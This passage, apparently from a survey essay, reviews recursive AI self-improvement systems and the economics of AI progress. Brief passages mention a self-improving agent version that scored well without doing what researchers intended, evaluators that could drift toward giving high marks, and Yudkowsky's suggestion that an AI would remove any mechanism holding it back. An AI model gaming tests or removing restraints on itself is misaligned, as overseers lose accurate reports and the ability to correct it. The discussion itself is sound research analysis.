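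The agents did not control which tasks they were scored on, how an agent entered the archive or how the system picked parents. A better score therefore meant only that an agent did better on tests that people had written. In one case, a version scored well without doing what the researchers had intended.

### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

The system relied on the test and self-improvement both being coding tasks. An agent that got better at SWE-bench was probably better at editing agents too. If the test had been writing poetry, an agent that improved at it wouldn't necessarily have become better at editing its own code. The agents also could not change the procedure that turned test results into proposals for new features.

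Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program. The first meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds remaining. It may rewrite anything in the program, including itself.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them specifically for coding. They did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing reward rules for training robots. Versions without self-improvement, or without an archive to explore from, made little or no progress.

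The most informative experiment took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They produced good graders. When the researchers tested which part was responsible, they found that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The hyperagents had therefore learned ways of improving programs that were separate from skill at any one task, including keeping a lasting memory of previous attempts and tracking how performance changed. These habits would help with most projects, so it is not surprising that they transferred.

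In the main experiments, the language models, tasks, scoring and method for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues reported only preliminary results from letting hyperagents change how the system chooses parents, and wrote that their results did not establish self-accelerating improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion. Each system in a sequence must help build the next, and each new system must achieve a similar gain with less effort than the last, or a bigger gain with the same effort.

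*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists the Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code as it runs, and hyperagents as systems with an editable improvement procedure. In MetaSkill-Evolve, one process improves an agent's skills and a slower one improves the skill of improving them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes this design and warns that benchmark gains alone do not show that such a system is safe or would improve at anything outside the tests.

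### Judging a program by its descendants

A coding agent can be tested directly, but its score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent with excellent notes on past failures might solve slightly fewer tasks today, because reading the notes takes time, and yet produce much better descendants. Dairy farmers can't measure a bull's own milk, so they have long judged bulls by how much milk their daughters give.

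In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018), the computer scientist Wenyi Wang gave this idea an exact form. Wang considered a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs with fixed probabilities. One program is the target, and a program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target. The system keeps its current program until that program generates one with a lower score, then switches to the new one.

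Wang's example has four programs, here called A, B, C and D, with A as the target:

| Program | What it generates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is the target | 0 |
| B | A 75% of the time, C 25% | 1.33 |
| C | A, B, C and D 25% each | 2.67 |
| D | B 58% of the time, D 42% | 3.06 |

B generates A three times in four and otherwise generates C, which the system rejects. The expected wait is therefore 1/0.75, or about 1.33 steps. C would need four steps on average if only A counted as progress, but switching to B also helps. If s is C's score, then

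s = 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.33 + 0.5 × s,

where the last term covers the half of cases in which the system stays with C. The solution is about 2.67.

D can never generate the target, A, but it often generates B, so its score is nearly as good as C's. A test that checked only a program's immediate products for the target would rate D as useless.

Each program's score depends on which programs the system will accept, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoided this apparent circularity by starting from the target and repeatedly adding whichever remaining program had the fewest expected steps. He proved that a program added later never scores better than one added earlier, so the scores stay consistent with which programs the system accepts.

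He then simulated random sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, a little over a million. The expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. The system reached the target in all 100 runs on one set of the largest size.

This isn't much evidence that real programs can improve so efficiently. Apart from the starting program, each simulated program could generate between 10 and 100 others, chosen at random, and in a large random network a few steps usually connect any two points. The scores also gave the system complete directions to the target. As Wang acknowledged, computing them took longer than checking every program to find the best one. He suggested that a practical system might score programs on program-design tasks instead.

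### Estimating the value of a lineage

Wang later led the team that built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates the quality of an agent's descendants from the ones that already exist. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term that the biologist Julian Huxley used for a lineage with a common ancestor. The estimate is the share of all the clade's test attempts that succeeded:

estimated value = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

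Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and each of its two children passes 9. Agent B passes only 9, but its children pass 12 and 15. A has the higher individual score, but its clade has 30 successes in 60 attempts while B's has 36, so the system would more often choose B as the next parent.

Wang and colleagues' method makes a random guess at each clade's true success rate, based on its record, and picks the clade with the highest guess. An agent with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it can still be picked when its estimate is not the highest. After every test, the system chooses whether to create another agent or test an existing one. It gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so strong descendants count for more in the estimate than weak ones.

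The clade estimates predicted long-term improvement much better than the measures used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The clade estimates had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-term improvement on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the older measures.

The effect on the final agents was smaller. The new method's best agent scored 56.7 percent on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3 and 50 percent for the other two methods' best agents. On a test of 60 tasks, those scores would mean 34, 32 and 30 correct answers. But the new method used less than half as much processor time, which may be the more important result. With a stronger language model, its agent also matched the best officially checked human-designed agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

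Wang and colleagues proved that a system that knew the true value of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every change uses the same amount. Schmidhuber's original machine had a single lifetime and had to use part of it to search for proofs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate clade values, and it is still judged by a benchmark that people wrote.

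### A model that sets its own problems

Mahoney's puzzle duel was supposed to avoid a fixed test by having the agents make up the puzzles. Its nearest modern relative is *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one language model both proposes programming puzzles and solves them. They are of three kinds:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
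- Given some inputs and outputs, write a program that connects them.

For example, the model might propose a program that squares a number and adds 3, along with the input 5. Software called a code executor runs the program and gets 28. The model may then have to predict the output for 5, or find an input that gives 28. The executor also rejects proposals that don't run, look unsafe or give different outputs on different runs.

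Finding an input can be much harder than checking one, as in Mahoney's example of factoring, so such puzzles have the property he wanted.

The duel had no reward for setting good puzzles. Absolute Zero rewards the model for proposing puzzles that it solves only some of the time. A puzzle it solves in two attempts out of ten earns a reward of 0.8, one it solves in nine out of ten earns 0.1, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. A puzzle only needs to be hard for the current model, so no one has to prove that it is hard, and the standard rises as the model improves.

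The trained model did better on mathematics and coding benchmarks than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems people had selected. People wrote those benchmarks, so the model's higher scores did not come just from setting itself easy puzzles.

But the "zero" in the name refers only to the additional training problems. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people chose the executor, the three kinds of puzzle, the reward and the learning method. The model gets better at both setting and solving puzzles, so part of the improver improves, but the learning method does not. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned a reward, whereas Mahoney's agents change at random and fight copies of themselves.

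### Improving the test

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes systems that also improve the test. Some research agents repeatedly strengthen the grading rules for their own reports. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves agents and their evaluators together, so that the test can remain useful as the agents improve. Someone still has to decide what makes one evaluator better than another. Otherwise, the system may favour evaluators that give high marks, much as one of Eurisko's heuristics received credit for the work of other heuristics.

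The programs compare as follows:

| Program | What changes | What produces the changes | Who wrote the test | Does the improver improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts and heuristics | Other heuristics | The game's designers and Lenat, with some control by the program | A little |
| STOP | The improver's code | The improver and a fixed language model | The researchers | Its code does |
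| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' code | The agents and a fixed model | The benchmarks' authors | Yes, as the agents get better at coding |
| Hyperagents | The agents' code, including the improvement procedure | The agents and fixed models | The benchmarks' authors | Yes, and the skill transfers to a new subject |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agents' code | The agents and a fixed model | The benchmarks' authors | Yes, and the system selects for it |
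| Absolute Zero | The language model | A fixed learning method | The model sets puzzles within the researchers' rules | Its puzzle-setting does |

### Work that no program can check

Most of these programs depend on being able to score thousands of attempts automatically and with little compute. Some research can also be scored this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

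The agents proposed training methods and data, and could see how the resulting models scored on public benchmarks for safety. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The researchers also tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations and on models several times larger, to check that the agents hadn't merely found ways to score well. The methods worked in these tests too.

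According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score for deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. If the original model had scored 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised it to 94 and the humans to 68. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), likewise found that agents outperformed people on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

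Choosing which research is worth doing is different, because no program can score an idea before someone tries it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this judgment on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements and said which proposal in each pair they preferred, and the benchmark kept only the labels they were strongly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another experienced researcher would agree on 77 percent.

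Coin tosses would score 50 percent on average. With 92 pairs, they would do as well as the best model about 4 percent of the time, so even the model's modest lead over chance is uncertain.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither the people nor the models had a fair chance. The commenter roughly estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the best model did little reasoning and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an alternative that ranks papers by how fast they gain citations. Citation rates are real outcomes, but they partly measure popularity.

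A program could still use a weak judge if the judge's errors were random, because repeated judgments would average them out, as a longer match does in Mahoney's duel. But a model that misjudges a proposal because it misunderstands the subject will usually give the same wrong answer if asked 200 more times.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors of this kind could convince researchers that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. A post about the paper explains that AI agents are likely to make the same mistakes because they share training data,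 methods and often the same underlying model. Human researchers also share biases, so human checks of the agents' work would catch only some of these errors.

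## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Hyperagents learned better ways of improving programs, but Zhang and colleagues did not show that progress sped up as a result. A system can get better at improving itself while the remaining improvements get harder to find. In his 2008 post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky predicted that these two effects would almost never balance. He thought a chain of improvements that feeds back into itself would "either flatline or blow up", because steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

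### Between a stall and an explosion

Let y be a system's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dy/dt = yᵖ.

If p = 1, each doubling of ability takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability becomes infinite within a finite time.

| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
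|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

Yudkowsky was right that exponential growth needs an exact balance in this equation. But a system with p = 0.9 hardly stalls. It improves a thousandfold in ten units of time, while its percentage growth rate only halves. The three curves also start so close together that they would be hard to distinguish using early measurements.

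Help from outside can produce steady growth without any exact balance. Suppose the number of researchers working on a technology grows by 4 percent a year, and the technology improves at a rate proportional to their number times the square root of its present level. Although p is only 0.5, the technology's growth settles at 8 percent a year. If it grew faster than that, the problems would get harder more quickly than the number of researchers grew, and growth would slow. If it grew more slowly, growth would speed up.

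Most industries seem to work like this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that p is well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has required more and more research. An AI project with a growing budget could likewise improve at a steady pace. Yudkowsky's prediction fits best when a system's outside supply of people, money and chips isn't growing.

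### Goetz on research within one field

Phil Goetz, a commenter on the post, called Yudkowsky's prediction its most important and controversial claim and asked for better support. He thought that knowledge feeds on itself only when people keep spreading it to new fields. Research that stays in one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, brings logarithmic returns, so constant progress takes exponentially growing resources. Goetz cited work by Nicholas Rescher from the 1970s and 1980s, and the rising investment that Moore's Law had required. An AI that keeps studying how to improve itself is working in a single field, so he expected its returns to be logarithmic too. (Mahoney's log n bound is a different claim, about the length of a program's shortest description.)

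Another commenter agreed that investment in chips had grown exponentially, but answered that the number of components on a chip had doubled much faster than the investment. Returns were increasing if measured by components, but diminishing if measured by how many moves ahead a chess program could look, because each further move multiplies the number of positions to examine.

The choice of units matters here. Suppose that each tenfold increase in total research brings one more insight, which is a logarithmic return. If every insight makes research ten times as fast, speed rises in proportion to total research, and growth is exponential. If every insight makes research only three times as fast, growth is slower than exponential. If it makes research a hundred times as fast, there is an explosion. Goetz's premise is compatible with all three outcomes, so it does not support his conclusion by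 itself. The outcome also depends on how many times the speed of research doubles each time total research doubles, which is close to what later models are meant to measure.

Goetz also suspected that some negative feedback would keep growth in check. Yudkowsky asked him for an example other than diminishing returns, and suggested one himself, the paperwork that bureaucracies add when times are good, which slows economic growth. He thought this problem came from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, so an AI would not have it. He also asked why an AI would not simply remove any mechanism that held it back. That answer works for paperwork, but an AI waiting for a chip factory or a long experiment can't remove the wait just by understanding it.

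### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson argued from economic history. He said one tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. For instance, a better furnace makes better steel, and better steel makes a better furnace. When such loops are short and strong, a set of tools can improve together very quickly, but these storms of mutual improvement usually end soon. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book, Hanson counted no more than three storms in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

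Hanson's examples of jumps were human brains, farming and industry. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years once they farmed, and every fifteen years after industry arrived. He did not think such jumps were over, and Yudkowsky notes that he had predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year once machines can do skilled human work. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could keep such growth to itself.

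Hanson illustrated this difficulty with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money. UberTool says it has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret, using them only to make its own toolmakers more productive. It expects its costs to eventually fall so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

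Hanson's doubts came from how widely people shared the gains from farming and industry. Competitors learn from one another's work, especially when they use common standards and designs. They also buy from each other, so the winner's gains benefit its suppliers. The form of life shared by everything living on Earth seems to have wiped out every alternative, but farmers and manufacturers left far more room for others. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily. He added that most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

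If UberTool employed 1 percent of the world's toolmakers and made them ten times as productive, they would produce about a tenth as many improvements as everyone else combined. Cut off from the outside world, UberTool would fall behind. If it could use all the improvements others made while hiding its own, its tools would improve about 10 percent faster than theirs, but only until others learned its secrets.

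Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of human brains, and that farming set too low a standard. He also proposed adding "recursivity" to Hanson's list of things that help one competitor pull ahead, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson was not sure he understood the term. In the UberTool example, the outcome depends on whether the toolmakers can use their tenfold advantage to become a hundred times as productive before their secrets leak and others can copy them.

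Hanson's real-world counterpart to UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show a thousand computer professionals working versions of hypertext, email and video conferencing, but these tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have changed much, because Engelbart would still have lacked the thousands of small insights behind it. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop, in which better tools help people build still better ones, had been too weak.

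The laboratory's failure fits both explanations. The laboratory also depended on outside funding, so the experiment ended before anyone could see whether it would have done better with more time. The case does count against the idea that a loop of mutually improving tools is enough for rapid growth, but neither of them believed that.

### Hines's six equations

In February 2009 Johnicholas Hines sent the SL4 list six equations, each with a short story, to make such disagreements more definite by letting people say which equation they had in mind and how their view differed. In the table, c is the system's capability, a is what an engineer adds to it each year, r is the fraction that the system adds to itself each year, and c₀ is the starting value.

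| Story | Equation | Solution | Successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer works on a system | dc/dt = a | c = c₀ + at | Each takes twice as long as the last |
| A system improves itself | dc/dt = rc | c = c₀e^(rt) | All take the same time |
| A system improves itself, but each step is harder | dc/dt = g/c | c = √(c₀² + 2gt) | Each takes four times as long as the last |
| Engineer and system work together | dc/dt = a + rc | c = (c₀ + a/r)e^(rt) − a/r | Lengthen towards a fixed time |
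| The system helps only above a threshold | dc/dt = a, then a + rc | A straight line, then the curve above | Lengthen, shorten at the threshold, then lengthen towards a fixed time |
| Part of the system can't change | dm/dt = kc, with 1/c = 1/n + 1/m | ln(m/m₀) + (m − m₀)/n = kt | Lengthen until no further doubling is possible |

In the third equation, g is a constant and capability eventually grows as the square root of time. If capability takes three years to go from 10 to 20, it takes another twelve to reach 40.

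Suppose the engineer adds 10 points of capability to the system each year, and the system adds 5 percent of its current capability. If it starts from zero, nearly all the early improvement comes from her. The two contribute equally when the system reaches 200 points, after about 14 years, and from then on the system contributes more.

Now suppose that the system can't help until it reaches 400 points. The engineer needs 40 years to get it there alone, instead of the 22 years they would have needed together. Progress then jumps from 10 points a year to 30. Hines thought that most rhetoric about artificial general intelligence relied on a threshold of this kind.

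The last equation describes a system Hines imagined, which has one part that it can modify and one that it can't, with speeds m and n. Each cycle of work has to pass through both parts, so their times add up. If both parts have a speed of 10, the whole system runs at 5. Making the modifiable part nine times faster raises the system's speed only to 9, and no further improvement to that part can bring it to 10.

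If k is 1 per year, the equation implies that the changeable part takes about 3.2 years to go from 1 to 10, while the speed of the whole rises from 0.9 to 5. Going from 10 to 90 takes another 10.2 years and raises the speed of the whole by only 4. The changeable part never stops improving, so someone who measured only that part would miss the ceiling on the speed of the whole.

None of these equations produces infinite capability in finite time. Even the system that improves itself without diminishing returns grows only exponentially. Yudkowsky's explosion would require replacing rc with a steeper term, such as rc².

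Doubling times can't distinguish several of the stories until people agree on how to measure capability. A programmer who measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can finish may see it double every year, while one who counts how many times that length has doubled would see capability rise by one point a year. The first would choose exponential growth from the table, and the second would choose an engineer working alone.

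A better test of whether a system drives its own improvement is to remove the engineer who works on it. If she was doing all the work, progress stops. If she and the system were working together, progress slows by the amount she contributed. If the system needs a certain level of ability to keep improving on its own, progress continues only if it has passed that level. A system that improves itself but has a part it cannot change doesn't need the engineer, so the test there is to speed up the part it can change and measure how much the whole system gains. If doubling that part's speed barely helps, the bottleneck is elsewhere.

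### Three attempts to measure the returns

In 2013 Yudkowsky reframed the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, and used k, the multiplication factor from nuclear reactors, to describe three possibilities. If returns are logarithmic, a system that invests w units of thought gains log(w), and reinvesting that gain brings it to only log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, this is a rise from 6.908 to 6.915, so improvement stops almost immediately. A k slightly above one would resemble ordinary economic growth, while a k well above one, with quick reinvestment, would produce an intelligence explosion.

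Yudkowsky favoured the view that returns are high, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this argument was incredibly oversimplified. It also relies on evidence about mutations in apes, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to improve software.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used data on software to consider what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. Developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at first. It would keep accelerating if each doubling of research effort produced more than one doubling of software efficiency, which would be enough to overcome diminishing returns.

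To estimate this, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which favours acceleration. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues show how much the answer depends on staff growth. By one estimate, the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability falls to a third each year. Each doubling of effort then yields about 1.6 doublings of efficiency if staff numbers double each year, but exactly one if they triple.

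The main weakness of the historical figures is that the computing power available for experiments also grew. Davidson acknowledged that it is very hard to separate the effects of two inputs that grew together. If faster chips caused much of the progress, a million automated researchers who have to share the same chips will achieve less than the figures suggest.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which first appeared in July 2026, breaks the loop into three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in its output for a 1 percent change in its input. If the product of the three elasticities is above one, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or computing power from outside. At exactly one,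 growth is exponential, and below one it gradually slows.

Cunningham and colleagues filled in the links as follows:

1. **Effort to algorithms.** Efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so this elasticity is about 1.
2. **Algorithms to capability.** Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
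3. **Capability to effort.** There is almost no direct evidence, so they worked out how strong this link would have to be.

For each improvement to lead to another of the same size, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. A gain of 6.5 points would then make research roughly 2.7 times as productive, which would make algorithms 2.7 times as efficient again, and so on.

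For a rough comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Scores had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach 15 percent per point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

At 9 percent, the product of the three links is about 0.56, which is too low for growth to sustain itself. In this model, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms from outside the loop still leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. A loop below the threshold can therefore more than double the long-run pace of progress, as long as people keep adding resources.

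The calibration is uncertain because the fourfold figure is a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues considered very likely too high, and it concerns engineering rather than research as a whole. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent, because progress also depends on experiments, data and larger training runs. Correcting for these two problems would make the loop weaker.

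Other corrections would make it stronger. The 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the benefit of each additional point has probably grown since. The first link also rests on older data. If efficiency now rises tenfold each year, as another estimate in the same paper suggests, while research effort still triples, the elasticity is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent average. Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, which is fair, since changing one input reverses the conclusion.

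The loop may also weaken as it runs. One version of the model divides an AI system's algorithms into those that AI can help to improve and those it can't, and adds up the computing that each group requires. The formula is the same as Hines's for a system with a fixed part. It leads to what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls unless AI becomes able to improve the second group.

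Computing power for experiments is the most obvious candidate for the fixed part. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far researchers can make up for a shortage of it, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One of their two models suggested that researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, while the other suggested that each is of little use without more of the other. The question remains open, and the answer could decide whether a software-only explosion is possible.

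### Evidence from AI companies

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a small but real self-improvement loop. It uses Gemini language models to write variations on a program and automatic tests to decide which to keep. One of its discoveries, a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, made that operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

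Those figures imply that the operation took about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only that much. Hines's equation predicts this kind of limit for a system with a large fixed part. If AlphaEvolve could keep finding new parts to improve, and each round saved 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Google DeepMind measured the loop's savings but not whether the faster training helped AlphaEvolve find its next improvement.

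Anthropic has described larger gains. In a video for investors, it said that moving its models to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, and that in 2026 its model Mythos did this for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help (transcript in Willison, 2026). It also said that improvements in training efficiency multiply together, and predicted that they will arrive faster and faster once Claude finds them by itself. Improvements that multiply but arrive at a constant rate produce only exponential growth. Faster growth than that would have to come from improvements arriving more often, which Anthropic predicted but did not report.

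The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in November. It added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

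The trend in time horizons seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The tasks may still overstate how well models do ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the real-work data.

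A time horizon measures progress, but it doesn't show whether there is a loop in which AI helps improve AI. Companies were multiplying their staff and computing power every year, which could produce a steady doubling even if AI contributed nothing to AI research. A shorter doubling time doesn't prove a loop either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that growth in its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes such acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, and it raised the pace without AI having to do much of the research.

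Estimates of what drives AI progress give slightly more direct evidence about the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such large gains from software make a software loop more plausible. But the computing power used to train models also grew four- or fivefold a year. By one estimate they cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, so computing power could still be the bottleneck. These figures don't measure how much of the progress AI itself produced.

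METR came closest to measuring the loop. For eleven weeks in 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

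If so, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without it. This is evidence that more capable AI speeds up research, an effect Cunningham and colleagues had found hard to estimate. But the 80 percent figure is a judgment, and most of the evidence behind it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic is secretive like UberTool, but it also sells its best tools to the public.

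A loop below the threshold could also roughly double the pace. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with a strength of 0.56 eventually multiplies outside growth by 2.3 but never sustains itself. To tell whether the loop is stronger than that, we would need to know whether the next gain in capability will raise the pace by more or less than the last one did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the report to mean that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

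The loop might also speed up only some abilities. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. If humans still have to choose what to study, that step could stay at the same speed while coding keeps getting faster.

Cunningham and colleagues suggested an experiment to measure the unknown effect of better models on research output. A company could randomly assign its researchers a newer or an older model and compare how much research they complete with the same computing power. If the newer model scored ten points higher on the Epoch index, its users would have to complete about four times as much research as users of the older model for the loop to reach the 15 percent threshold.
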